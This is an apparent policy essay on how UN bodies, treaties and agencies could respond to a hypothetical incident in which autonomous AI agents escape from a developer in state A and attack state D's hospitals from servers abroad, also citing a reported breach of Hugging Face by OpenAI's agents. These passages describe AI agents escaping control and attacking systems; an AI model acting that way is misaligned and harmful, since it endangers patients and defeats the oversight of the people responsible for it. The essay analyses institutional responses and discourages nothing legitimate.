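3. The IAEA offers what resources it has, forwards the request to others who may be able to help, and coordinates their work if the requesting state wants it to.
4. The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory. The foreign team keeps its own leader, who supervises its people and equipment.
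5. Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time, after consulting the other.

The convention also settles legal questions that would take days to negotiate during an emergency. The requesting state must give the foreign team immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what it does on duty. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state also handles any claims for damage the team causes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. States can opt out of these provisions when they join. An AI treaty would need similar terms, because an engineer repairing a hospital's records could easily delete some of them.

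The IAEA has run the Response and Assistance Network (RANET) since 2000 to put the convention into practice. Governments register experts and equipment in eight fields, such as medical support and the search for lost radioactive material. By March 2024, 43 countries had registered, according to Gulf Today (2024). Registering does not automatically oblige a country to help, according to the IAEA leaflet *RANET*. The United Arab Emirates, for example, still decides each request through its own approval process.

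When a request arrives, the IAEA's emergency centre assesses it and gives initial advice. It may then send a small fact-finding mission, which recommends whether more teams should follow (IAEA, *International assistance*). *EPR-RANET 2018*, the manual for the agency's assistance network, distinguishes field teams, which travel to the emergency, from specialists who give support from their own offices. A written plan sets out who does what and the financial, diplomatic and practical arrangements.

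Countries have used the network both in small incidents and during a war. A photograph published by the IAEA (2016) shows a member of a Mexican field team in Honduras in October 2010, inspecting a radioactive source recovered there. Ukraine has received equipment and other assistance through the network, according to the IAEA (2023). These cases don't show how often countries have turned requests down.

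An AI version could be faster, because most of the specialists wouldn't need to travel. D could send copies of its logs to analysts in several countries within hours, while a small field team helped the hospitals restore their records. The nuclear manual also provides for registering resources that belong to private entities. An AI network would depend heavily on that, since many of the people who understand these systems work for companies.

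State A would have no say over help that D requested for its own territory, which makes assistance one of the easiest powers to agree on. But a team confined to D's territory could get D's hospitals working again while the agents continued to attack them from B and C.

### Establishing the facts

When a government disputes the facts, D needs findings that other governments will believe, as well as technical help. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism exists to provide such findings about alleged uses of chemical and biological weapons.

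The General Assembly set up the Mechanism through resolution 42/37 C in 1987, and the Security Council encouraged its use in resolution 620 the following year. Any member state can report a suspected attack to the Secretary-General. He decides whether to investigate and assembles a team from a list of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. The team takes samples, interviews witnesses and examines the site, and the Secretary-General then passes its findings to member states. He doesn't need a Security Council vote to begin, so no permanent member can veto an investigation.

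But he does need permission to enter. In March 2013 the Syrian government asked for an investigation into an attack at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. Other governments reported further attacks, and Syria and the UN spent months arguing over which places the inspectors could visit. The team reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of the city. The inspectors got there on 26 August and reported on 16 September that they had "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin.

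The team's mandate was to find out whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who was responsible. A similar limit would do less harm in the test case, because B and C don't have to know who made the agents before they switch off servers that are attacking hospitals. They only need good evidence that the attacks come from those servers. The body could also report sooner and avoid its worst argument with A if it left the developer's identity for later.

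The evidence would also be easier to reach than it was in Syria. D holds the hospitals' records, and the hosting companies in B and C hold the servers, so investigators could do most of the early work without A's permission. They would still need it to get the developer's records. But attackers can forge or delete logs, and D's government might leave out records that made its hospitals look careless. Investigators should compare D's logs with those from B and C before relying on either.

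Three weeks from site visit to report would be far too slow. An AI body should publish provisional findings within a day, state how confident it is in them, and correct them as more evidence arrives. It will sometimes be wrong in public, which is uncomfortable for an international organisation, but even a perfect report would be of little use to D after the hospitals have recovered.

An Assembly resolution could authorise this kind of investigation, but it could not compel A to open a laboratory to inspectors. A treaty could, if A had joined it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another, which has no right to refuse. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the political consequences or a retaliatory request, so a formal right to inspect could be less useful than it appears.

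### Recommending measures

The body could recommend action based on its findings. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can recommend temporary measures during an international emergency, and governments are free to ignore them. An AI body's founding treaty or resolution could give it the same power, so it would not need anyone's consent for each recommendation.

In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argue that a UN institution for AI should build norms and consensus instead of acting as a technical regulator. Expertise and computing power belong mostly to a few companies, largely in the United States, and the UN has little ability to supervise them. Hausenloy and Dennis would still have the UN advocate a halt to dangerous research, but they wouldn't give it the power to order one.

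They are right about the shortage of expertise, but it is a problem for recommendations as well as binding orders. If the body told B to switch off the wrong servers, B would lose faith in it whether or not the instruction was binding. The body needs some competent analysts for either power, and a duty to write down its evidence would help to keep its recommendations and orders well founded.

In the test case, the body would recommend that B and C isolate a list of servers and preserve their contents, and that A's developer keep its records. A might well refuse. B and C would probably comply, since they gain nothing from the attack and may be hearing from other worried governments. Their hosting companies could hesitate because customers might sue them for cutting off a service. B and C could address this beforehand by passing laws that protect companies that follow the body's advice in good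 faith. This small change might achieve more than giving the body greater power over A.

### Requiring a suspension

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) goes much further. It proposes that countries agree on ways to respond together quickly when they identify a potentially catastrophic risk. They could suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the paper, with contributors from universities and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

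The proposal lists these measures but doesn't specify who would decide on them, by what vote, or which states and companies would have to obey. Elsewhere the report suggests a UN platform with a General Assembly mandate and "necessary implementation and oversight authority", with conventions gradually creating duties for states. Nearly all of the platform's binding power would have to come from those conventions, because the Assembly has no binding power over governments to pass on. The report cites the WHO's Emergency Committee as a precedent for the emergency measures, which is odd because the committee only advises the Director-General and cannot halt anything.

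The test case exposes other gaps:

- Suspending experiments would stop A's developer from creating more agents. It would do nothing about the ones already in B and C.
- Halting deployment might not apply at all, because the agents escaped before any release. A treaty should cover any running system, whatever stage of development it has reached.
- Freezing financial flows could mean blocking payments for the rented servers, which might stop the agents from renting more. If it meant freezing the developer's bank accounts, it would put pressure on the company but would be unlikely to help the hospitals that day.

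The programme's 2026 report recommends a more modest form of joint response, with specialist contact points across borders, criteria for escalation, response deadlines and joint exercises. It also argues that responsibilities should follow each party's actual control over models and their uses. That principle suits a suspension power. Under it, the hosting companies in B and C would be responsible for suspending the servers, and A's developer for suspending the model. The newer proposals are easier to carry out, but they would not give D the power to compel anyone.

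A binding power would also have to work through national law. Treaties normally bind states, and a hosting company in B answers to B's government, so the body would send its order to B. B would then need a law that allowed officials to pass the order on and punish a company that ignored it. Many countries couldn't yet carry out such an order. In the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI, a category that includes legal means of suspending or withdrawing a system. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, so the worldwide figure may well be lower.

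Governments would be more willing to accept such orders if obeying them did less damage. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know that essential services can survive it. He is writing about catastrophic incidents, but the reasoning also applies to smaller ones. If clinics in B had backup systems outside the affected data centre, B's government could agree within minutes to switch the centre off. Without backups, it might reasonably take all night to decide.

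The safest version of this power would be narrow. The body could require a host state to isolate named servers for a few days, based on evidence shared with that state. The order would lapse unless renewed. B and C could accept that in a treaty without giving up control of their whole computing industries. A would face a harder choice, because an order to its developer could halt work on a valuable model.

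### Whether companies and national agencies would be faster

A sceptic could argue that none of this is necessary, because companies and national agencies can act sooner than any international body. The best evidence for that view is Hugging Face, whose co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, The Indian Express reported. The company didn't have to wait for an international team or a UN vote. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the same meeting that bodies like the Council should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity.

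Sceptics are right that a company can respond to an attack on its own systems faster than an international body can. The company's engineers can see the attack as it happens, and they would start work while an official abroad was still reading the first report. A company should not need the body's permission to defend itself.

But Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim because it employs people who know how AI models work. Delangue was also describing his own company's performance, so his account deserves some caution. The company could protect only its own systems, which left OpenAI to contain the agents. OpenAI accepted that the agents were probably its own, but in the test case, A's government disputes the link.

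Delangue also said that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Developers restrict their models partly to keep attackers from misusing them, but the same limits can hinder defenders. Unlike Hugging Face, a hospital in D might not know where to find an alternative, or might have nobody who could run it. An international body could agree with developers in advance on emergency access for defenders, then confirm that D's request was genuine.

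That would matter most in countries with few specialists of their own. Low-income countries have hardly any incident response teams, so if the response were left to national agencies, there would often be nobody to respond. Kratsios's proposal to build domestic capacity is sensible, but training a team takes years and D's hospitals need one this week. D could ask a friendly neighbour directly, as the nuclear convention also allows. The body would add a list of who is available and terms everyone had already agreed. This benefit is fairly modest, but it would cost little to provide.

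When the home state refuses to cooperate, faster national agencies don't solve the problem. A's agencies are the best placed to act, but they answer to the government that disputes the facts. D's agencies have no authority in B or C. A hosting company there might be reluctant to cut off a paying customer based on a foreign health ministry's claim, especially if a permanent member of the Security Council disputed it. An independent finding would give the company and its government a better reason to act.

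The body should therefore leave an incident to the developer and its home state as long as they are dealing with it and the victims can cope. In the Hugging Face case, it would have had little to do except warn other companies. In the test case, it would have to act on the first day, and most of its work would be with D and the two host countries. It would have no power over A's developer unless A had accepted its authority by treaty or the Security Council ordered A to cooperate.

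## What the Security Council can authorise, and what a veto stops

The Security Council could order state A to cooperate even if A had never signed a treaty on AI, but in the test case A can veto the order.

### From an incident to a binding order

An order to switch off servers would rest on Articles 39 to 42 of the UN Charter, which are in Chapter VII, and on Article 25, which applies to the Security Council's decisions generally.

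1. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It needs this finding before it can impose measures under Article 41 or 42.
2. Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures, to keep the situation from getting worse while it decides what else to do. These measures don't affect anyone's legal claims.
3. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. Its examples include breaking off economic relations and interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication".
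4. Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces if the Council considers measures under Article 41 inadequate.
5. Under Article 25, UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.

The Council can combine several of these steps in one resolution. Whether a government has to obey depends on the wording. If the Council "decides" that states shall do something, they must do it, but if it "urges" them, they can decline. Article 40 uses "calls upon", which is ambiguous, so a draft meant to bind B and C should use a stronger verb, such as "decides".

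On the first day of the test case, the Council could use Article 40 to require B and C to isolate the servers and A to preserve its developer's records. A could comply while still denying that the agents were the developer's. Article 41 would support a longer shutdown, because "other means of communication" can reasonably include internet traffic, although its drafters were thinking of telegraph lines in 1945. Appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could order others. Article 42 would in theory permit an attack on a data centre, but an attack would be pointless here because B and C can cut the power themselves.

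The Council has used these powers against a government that refused to cooperate with an investigation. In March 1992 it ordered all states to cut air links with Libya, which had not surrendered two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. In Resolution 748, it treated Libya's failure to comply as part of the threat to peace. D could make a similar argument if A withheld the developer's logs, but Libya had no veto with which to block the resolution.

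### Whether failing hospitals threaten the peace

There is no settled view of when an AI incident amounts to a threat to the peace. *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation's September 2026 study of the Council, calls this question "underdeveloped". The Council's founders expected it to deal with identifiable actors, but AI incidents often involve private companies and software that outsiders can't inspect.

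This problem is more political than legal. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has found threats in civil wars, terrorism and an epidemic. As the epidemic shows, the Council can find a threat without blaming anyone, so D wouldn't have to prove who made the agents. D would need that proof only to claim that A had broken international law, and even tracing the agents to A's developer wouldn't be enough. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), from an independent group that follows the Council, explains that D would have to link A's government to the attack. D could show that the government controlled, funded or supported the operation, or at least knew of it and tolerated it.

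The scale of the harm may be a bigger obstacle. The Council met on 8 November 2024 to discuss ransomware attacks on hospitals, but took no decision, even though the head of the WHO told members that such attacks could be a matter of life and death. Some governments would treat an attack on hospitals in one country as a police matter. D would have a better case if the agents were spreading to other countries, or if its armed forces were starting to suspect a deliberate attack by A. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond* also feared that interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war, and thought such risks fell squarely within the Council's mandate.

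### Who can block which vote

A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so the five permanent members can't pass one without the votes of at least four elected members. Any seven members can also block a draft by not voting for it.

A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, even though Article 27 of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. The Council has accepted this interpretation since the 1940s, and the International Court of Justice endorsed it in 1971. China abstained on the Libyan sanctions, for example, and they passed with ten votes in favour. A government in A's position could likewise let a measure through without endorsing it.

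Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and Article 52(3), which deals with settlement through regional organisations. The rule doesn't apply to Chapter VII, so it wouldn't stop A from voting on measures under that chapter. In 1945 the major powers accepted that they should not vote on recommendations about their own disputes, but they insisted on keeping their vote when the Council could compel them to act.

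Even under Chapter VI, members have rarely applied the rule since 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann. A could also argue that it isn't a party to any dispute, because nobody has shown that its developer was involved.

A permanent member can't veto procedural decisions, which need only nine votes. In January 2022 Russia opposed a public meeting about its troops near Ukraine, but the meeting went ahead because ten members voted for it. A state can bring its case to the Council even if it isn't a Council member.

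| Step in the test case | What it needs | Can A stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting and hear from D | Nine votes | No |
| Issue a statement by the Council's president | The agreement of all fifteen members | Yes, and so can any other member |
| Send investigators | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, unless it has to abstain as a party to a dispute |
| Find a threat to the peace | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
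| Order B and C to isolate the servers | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| Order A to hand over records | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |

The last three steps would probably form a single resolution, so A would have to vote against the Council's action only once.

A permanent member can veto an investigation, even though an investigation doesn't force anyone to do anything. The governments that sponsored the Charter explained in June 1945 that an investigation could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, and they wanted the veto to apply from the start.

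Russia used this power to end an investigation in Syria. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks there. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. Two days later, the team reported that the Syrian government was responsible for releasing sarin at Khan Shaykhun. In November Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, and the team had to close. If an AI body needed the Council's permission to investigate, it could lose that permission in the same way when its findings became inconvenient to a permanent member.

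### How the threat of a veto changes a draft

Much of a permanent member's influence would come before any vote. One or two Council members usually write a draft and circulate it, often with a deadline for objections. A permanent member that objects doesn't have to mention its veto, because the others already know it has one. The drafters can then change the text, abandon it or make the objecting state cast its veto in public.

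Suppose D's allies circulate a draft that blames A's developer, orders B and C to isolate the servers and gives A twelve hours to hand over its logs. After A objects, the drafters remove the blame, require A only to preserve the logs, and let the order lapse after 72 hours unless the Council renews it. A might now abstain, especially if its officials privately suspect that the agents came from the developer and want them stopped. D would get the servers isolated, but without the logs it still wouldn't know whether more copies were running. D would probably be better off accepting this, because its hospitals are turning patients away.

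Security Council members can find it difficult to agree even on non-binding texts. In September 2026 they were preparing the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and talks over its wording on technology were reportedly tense (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

The Council can act quickly when its members agree. It unanimously adopted a resolution on the attacks of 11 September 2001 the day after they happened. Its handling of two disease outbreaks shows the difference that agreement makes.

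### Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020

On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177 on the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. About 130 states co-sponsored it, an exceptionally large number. The Council found that the extent of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, urged governments to send medical staff and supplies, and called on them to lift travel restrictions on the affected countries. The UN then set up an emergency mission for Ebola.

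The Council agreed easily because Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked for help and no permanent member was accused of wrongdoing. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, pushed for action. The Council moved quickly once it took up the matter, but by the time of the vote almost six months had passed since the WHO publicly reported the outbreak, and more than 2,500 people had died.

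The Council took much longer over COVID-19. On 23 March 2020 Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could deal with the pandemic. France and Tunisia led work on a resolution to support him, but China wanted it to mention the WHO and the United States, which accused the WHO of helping China to hide the early spread of the virus, objected. On 8 May the United States rejected a compromise that referred only to "specialised health agencies".

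The Council adopted Resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. All fifteen members voted for it, and the text didn't name the WHO. It demanded a halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda, with exceptions for operations against some terrorist groups, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Because the dispute happened during drafting, the voting record shows no veto. Counting vetoes therefore underestimates how often the permanent members stop or delay action.

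The test case is closer to COVID-19 than to Ebola, since A can use its veto to protect its reputation. D should also be cautious about relying on the Ebola precedent. Resolution 2177 shows that an emergency can threaten the peace without involving an army, but it didn't invoke Chapter VII or impose binding orders. An equally successful resolution on AI would bring D offers of help but leave B and C free to keep their servers running.

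### The Council's first meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China's representative compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse", while the American one objected to its use for censorship or repression. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024. Guterres told members at that meeting that every moment of delay in setting international guardrails increased the risk for everyone (UN Geneva, 2024). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting, a debate that opened on 24 September 2025 and continued over the next two days.

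Members have also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, informal sessions they can host without the whole Council's agreement. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists one in December 2023 on AI and disinformation and one in April 2025 on making AI safe and inclusive.

Members disagreed at these meetings over whether the Council should deal with AI at all. Most accepted that the misuse of AI could threaten peace, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some wanted the Council to follow the technology closely to prevent threats. Others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia was particularly concerned that the Council would pre-empt talks already under way there. Four countries later issued a statement urging governments to work together on emerging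 risks. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement was carefully worded and did not claim a role for the Council in governing AI.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency to hold the first Council meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI fell within the Council's responsibilities because it was making knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses more accessible in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The meeting took place two months after the Hugging Face breach, on the same day that Australia's prime minister disclosed the June intrusion into the Medicare statistics service.

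Four outside speakers made proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised:

- Yoshua Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common ways to measure what models can do, rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats.
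- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common safety tests and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
- Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also argued for more open-source AI, to keep power from collecting in a few companies and countries.

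Altman and Amodei asked for rules that would apply to their own companies, which makes their requests more credible, though common standards can also suit large companies that can afford to meet them. Delangue has an interest too, since his company hosts open models. His idea of sharing traces would probably help D most, because traces could show where the agents started and whether others were still running. Altman's secure channels could carry D's warning to B and C. But all these proposals concern standards, information or future agreements, and none is a request for the Council to use its binding powers.

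Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said legislators in each country should make the rules for their own people. He supported international dialogue as long as it did not move towards global governance.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported that he also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight. Britain and France, which also hold vetoes, were more supportive of international action. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN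 for global safety rules* (2026), Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework.

These speeches do not commit governments to a particular vote. A one-off order to isolate servers would not create a global regulator, so the United States could support one without contradicting Kratsios, particularly if American hospitals were also under attack. China could support emergency cooperation in principle and still oppose an order aimed at a Chinese developer.

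The meeting was a briefing, with no public record of a resolution or agreed statement. The Council didn't decide whether an AI incident could threaten the peace, or what would happen after one.

### What followed in November

The main institutional change since then has been modest. Latvia and Greece set up an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which Security Council Report had recommended in March 2026. The group first met on 18 November. It could save time in an emergency by giving members a shared understanding of the technical evidence beforehand. But it cannot issue orders, and *Aware but Unwired* found that the permanent members were too far from agreement to create a formal body.

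Latvia also chaired an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to keep technological competition from destabilising international peace, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Latvia's ambassador had already said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI, which she said was the General Assembly's job (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). The Council could still respond to an incident, since it can act on a particular threat without regulating a whole industry.

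Fu's speech at the debate was less encouraging for D. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reported that he supported a central role for the UN in governing technology, but warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' affairs. He may have been criticising American trade restrictions, but China could use the same reasoning to resist a finding that an AI incident threatened international peace.

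### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto argue that it keeps the major powers inside the UN. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Germany, Japan and Italy left in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, smaller countries tried to narrow the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show what would happen if they succeeded.

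The argument carries some weight for AI. The United States and China lead its development, so a response system that drove either country out would lose its best chance of seeing many developers' records.

A second defence is that the veto prevents the Council from issuing orders that nobody could enforce. Suppose the other fourteen members ordered A to open its developer's laboratory. All the permanent members have nuclear weapons, and no government would send troops into A to collect log files. Economic sanctions might take months to work and would hurt the countries that imposed them. If A ignored the order, the next state to receive one might be more inclined to do the same.

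Critics reply that permanent members use the veto far beyond such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* reports complaints that its growing use has paralysed the Council over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine. The test case supports the critics. An order to B and C would be enforceable, would place little burden on A and would not endanger A's security, yet A could veto it as easily as an order to invade. The threat to leave the UN is also less convincing than it was in 1945, because a permanent member that left would give up its veto over everyone else's proposals.

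The defenders are therefore persuasive about orders directed at A, but much less so about investigations or orders directed at willing host states. A narrower veto would be better, but amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so A could block that too. Manulak (2026), in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World*, is more hopeful that a world with several centres of power could help the UN overcome its structural barriers to collective security. A wider spread of power might create new coalitions, but it would not change the voting rule.

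A's veto would only stop the Council from requiring B and C to act. Both governments could still switch off the servers voluntarily, and D could ask the General Assembly to recommend that they do.

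## Decision rules that no single state can block

No government has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and several treaties let an official or a majority of members act over one government's objection. Decisions made this way are harder for a single state to block than a Security Council vote, but most have much less force.

### Emergency sessions of the General Assembly

In 1950 the permanent members of the Security Council were split over the Korean War, and the General Assembly responded by adopting the Uniting for Peace resolution. The resolution lets the Assembly take up an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

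In the test case the procedure would work as follows:

1. Nine members of the Security Council refer the matter to the Assembly. The vote is procedural, so A can't veto it. If D can't find nine, a majority of all UN members (97 of 193) can request a session instead.
2. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours if it isn't already sitting.
3. A recommendation on peace and security passes if two thirds of the members voting for or against support it. Abstentions don't count.

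The Assembly has held eleven of these emergency special sessions, seven at the Council's request and four at the request of UN members, according to United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024). Some lawyers think a permanent member must cast a veto first, but most accept that the threat of one is enough. The majority's reading would help D, because A may be able to stop a draft without a vote.

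A two-thirds majority would be hard to reach on AI. The Russian text that an Assembly committee adopted in November 2026 won only 58% of the votes cast. D's request would be narrower and attract more sympathy, but A would have allies, and some governments would worry about setting a precedent that could apply to their own companies.

The UN General Assembly can act fast when enough members agree. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russian troops stayed. Uniting for Peace gives the Assembly a faster procedure but no powers beyond those in the UN Charter.

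The procedure is also needed less than it was in 1950, when the Assembly met for about three months a year. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the Assembly now meets throughout the year and often deals with a crisis while the Council is still discussing it. D could therefore raise its case at an ordinary meeting, although an emergency session would attract more attention.

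### The 1956 force in Egypt

The Assembly's first use of Uniting for Peace was also its most ambitious. On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a plan it had agreed with Britain and France, which wanted to reverse Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France vetoed an American draft resolution telling Israel to withdraw. The Council then voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly, a decision the two governments couldn't veto.

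The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, doubted that a ceasefire would last without further UN action and proposed an international force. On 4 November the Assembly asked Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld for a plan within 48 hours. The Assembly set up a command the next day and approved Hammarskjöld's principles for the force on 7 November. The first soldiers of the UN Emergency Force reached Egypt on 15 November, 16 days after the vetoes.

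This is the best precedent for D, since the UN had never assembled such a force before and two permanent members were parties to the war. But the Assembly's votes were only part of the reason Britain and France gave way. The United States was refusing to support the falling pound, and both governments had said they would stop fighting if a UN force took over. Both abstained when the Assembly created the command, then voted for the plan two days later. State A might not need a way to back down, as Britain and France did.

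The Assembly also couldn't send the force into Egypt without Egypt's permission. According to UN Peacekeeping, Egypt's government first asked what the soldiers would do, how long they would stay and whether they would remain near the canal after the British and French left. Hammarskjöld assured the government that the force could not stay if Egypt withdrew its consent, and Egypt agreed on 14 November.

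In 1962 the International Court of Justice confirmed the legal basis for this arrangement. It found that the Assembly could recommend measures such as a peacekeeping force, but needed the host state's consent because only the Council has enforcement powers (United Nations University's *United Nations Emergency Force* (2024)).

Hammarskjöld and Egypt had also made a "good faith agreement". Egypt promised to take its acceptance of the force into account when exercising its sovereign rights, and the UN said it was willing to keep the force there until its task was complete. The agreement did not settle who would decide when the task was complete.

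The force helped keep the border quiet for ten years. On 16 May 1967, with tension rising between Israel and Syria, Egypt's military asked the UN soldiers to leave their posts, and Egyptian troops began moving into the UN's positions. Secretary-General U Thant asked Israel to accept the force on its side of the border, but Israel refused. Thant did not bring the matter to the Security Council because he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to block each other. Egypt formally requested the force's withdrawal on 18 May, and Thant agreed. War broke out on 5 June, before the last UN soldiers had left, and 15 of them died in the fighting.

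Thant's critics thought he had given in too quickly and that Egypt had broken the good faith agreement. They had a point about the agreement, but he probably could not have enforced it. The force had shrunk to 3,378 people, and India and Yugoslavia had already decided to withdraw their contingents whatever he did. UN Peacekeeping adds that keeping soldiers in Egypt against its will would have discouraged other countries from accepting peacekeepers later.

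B and C would be in Egypt's position if an AI body wanted to send engineers to their data centres. Their consent would need clearer terms than Egypt's. For example, they could agree to give 72 hours' notice before withdrawing it, so that A could not persuade B to reconnect the servers overnight. B could still break that promise, but only openly.

Work that doesn't require entering a country is easier to authorise. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, the Assembly created a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there. The body did not need Syria's consent, although Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The Assembly could create a similar team for AI incidents to study logs from B, C and D without waiting for A.

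### A debate after every veto

The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast*, adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of a Security Council veto, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with the same situation. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and 83 countries sponsored it, including Britain, France and the United States.

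The state that cast the veto may speak first in the debate. It doesn't have to explain itself, but every permanent member that has used the veto since then has chosen to speak.

Permanent members had cast 20 vetoes under the rule by the end of the Assembly's 80th session in September 2026, according to United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a handbook entry with later updates. Fourteen each led to a debate under the rule, but none of those debates produced a resolution. Emergency special sessions dealt with the other six vetoes.

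The debates took place 8 to 18 days after the veto. In the test case, D's hospitals might have recovered by then, or the agents might have spread to several more countries. The rule also requires an actual veto, so A could avoid the debate by objecting to a draft early.

Some reformers want a standing working group to prepare resolutions for these debates. Security Council Report notes that such a group could make a resolution more likely, but could also add bureaucracy to work that interested governments already do. For AI, a short model resolution that D's diplomats could fill in would bring much the same benefit without a new committee.

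The 2022 rule helps mainly by making a veto more embarrassing. That might discourage A from blocking an order to isolate servers abroad, since the order would do A very little harm, but it is unlikely to persuade A to open its developer's records.

### Health emergencies declared by one official

A treaty can avoid a vote by giving the decision to one person. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the WHO decides, without a vote by governments, whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern".

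The Director-General first consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If they don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can still go ahead after asking an Emergency Committee of outside experts for advice. The affected country can put its case to the committee. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus used this freedom in July 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in many countries. Nine members of the committee had opposed the declaration and six had supported it.

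A single decision-maker can be slow. The WHO took more than four months to declare the 2014 Ebola outbreak an emergency. Internal documents later obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies, even though none of those countries had a veto. The head of an AI body could hesitate in the same way, especially if an affected country paid a large share of the budget.

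Governments don't always follow the recommendations that come with a WHO emergency declaration. When Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, he advised against restricting travel and trade, but within days many countries closed their borders to travellers from China, perhaps rightly. A declaration still gives health ministries a clear warning and a reason to release money and staff.

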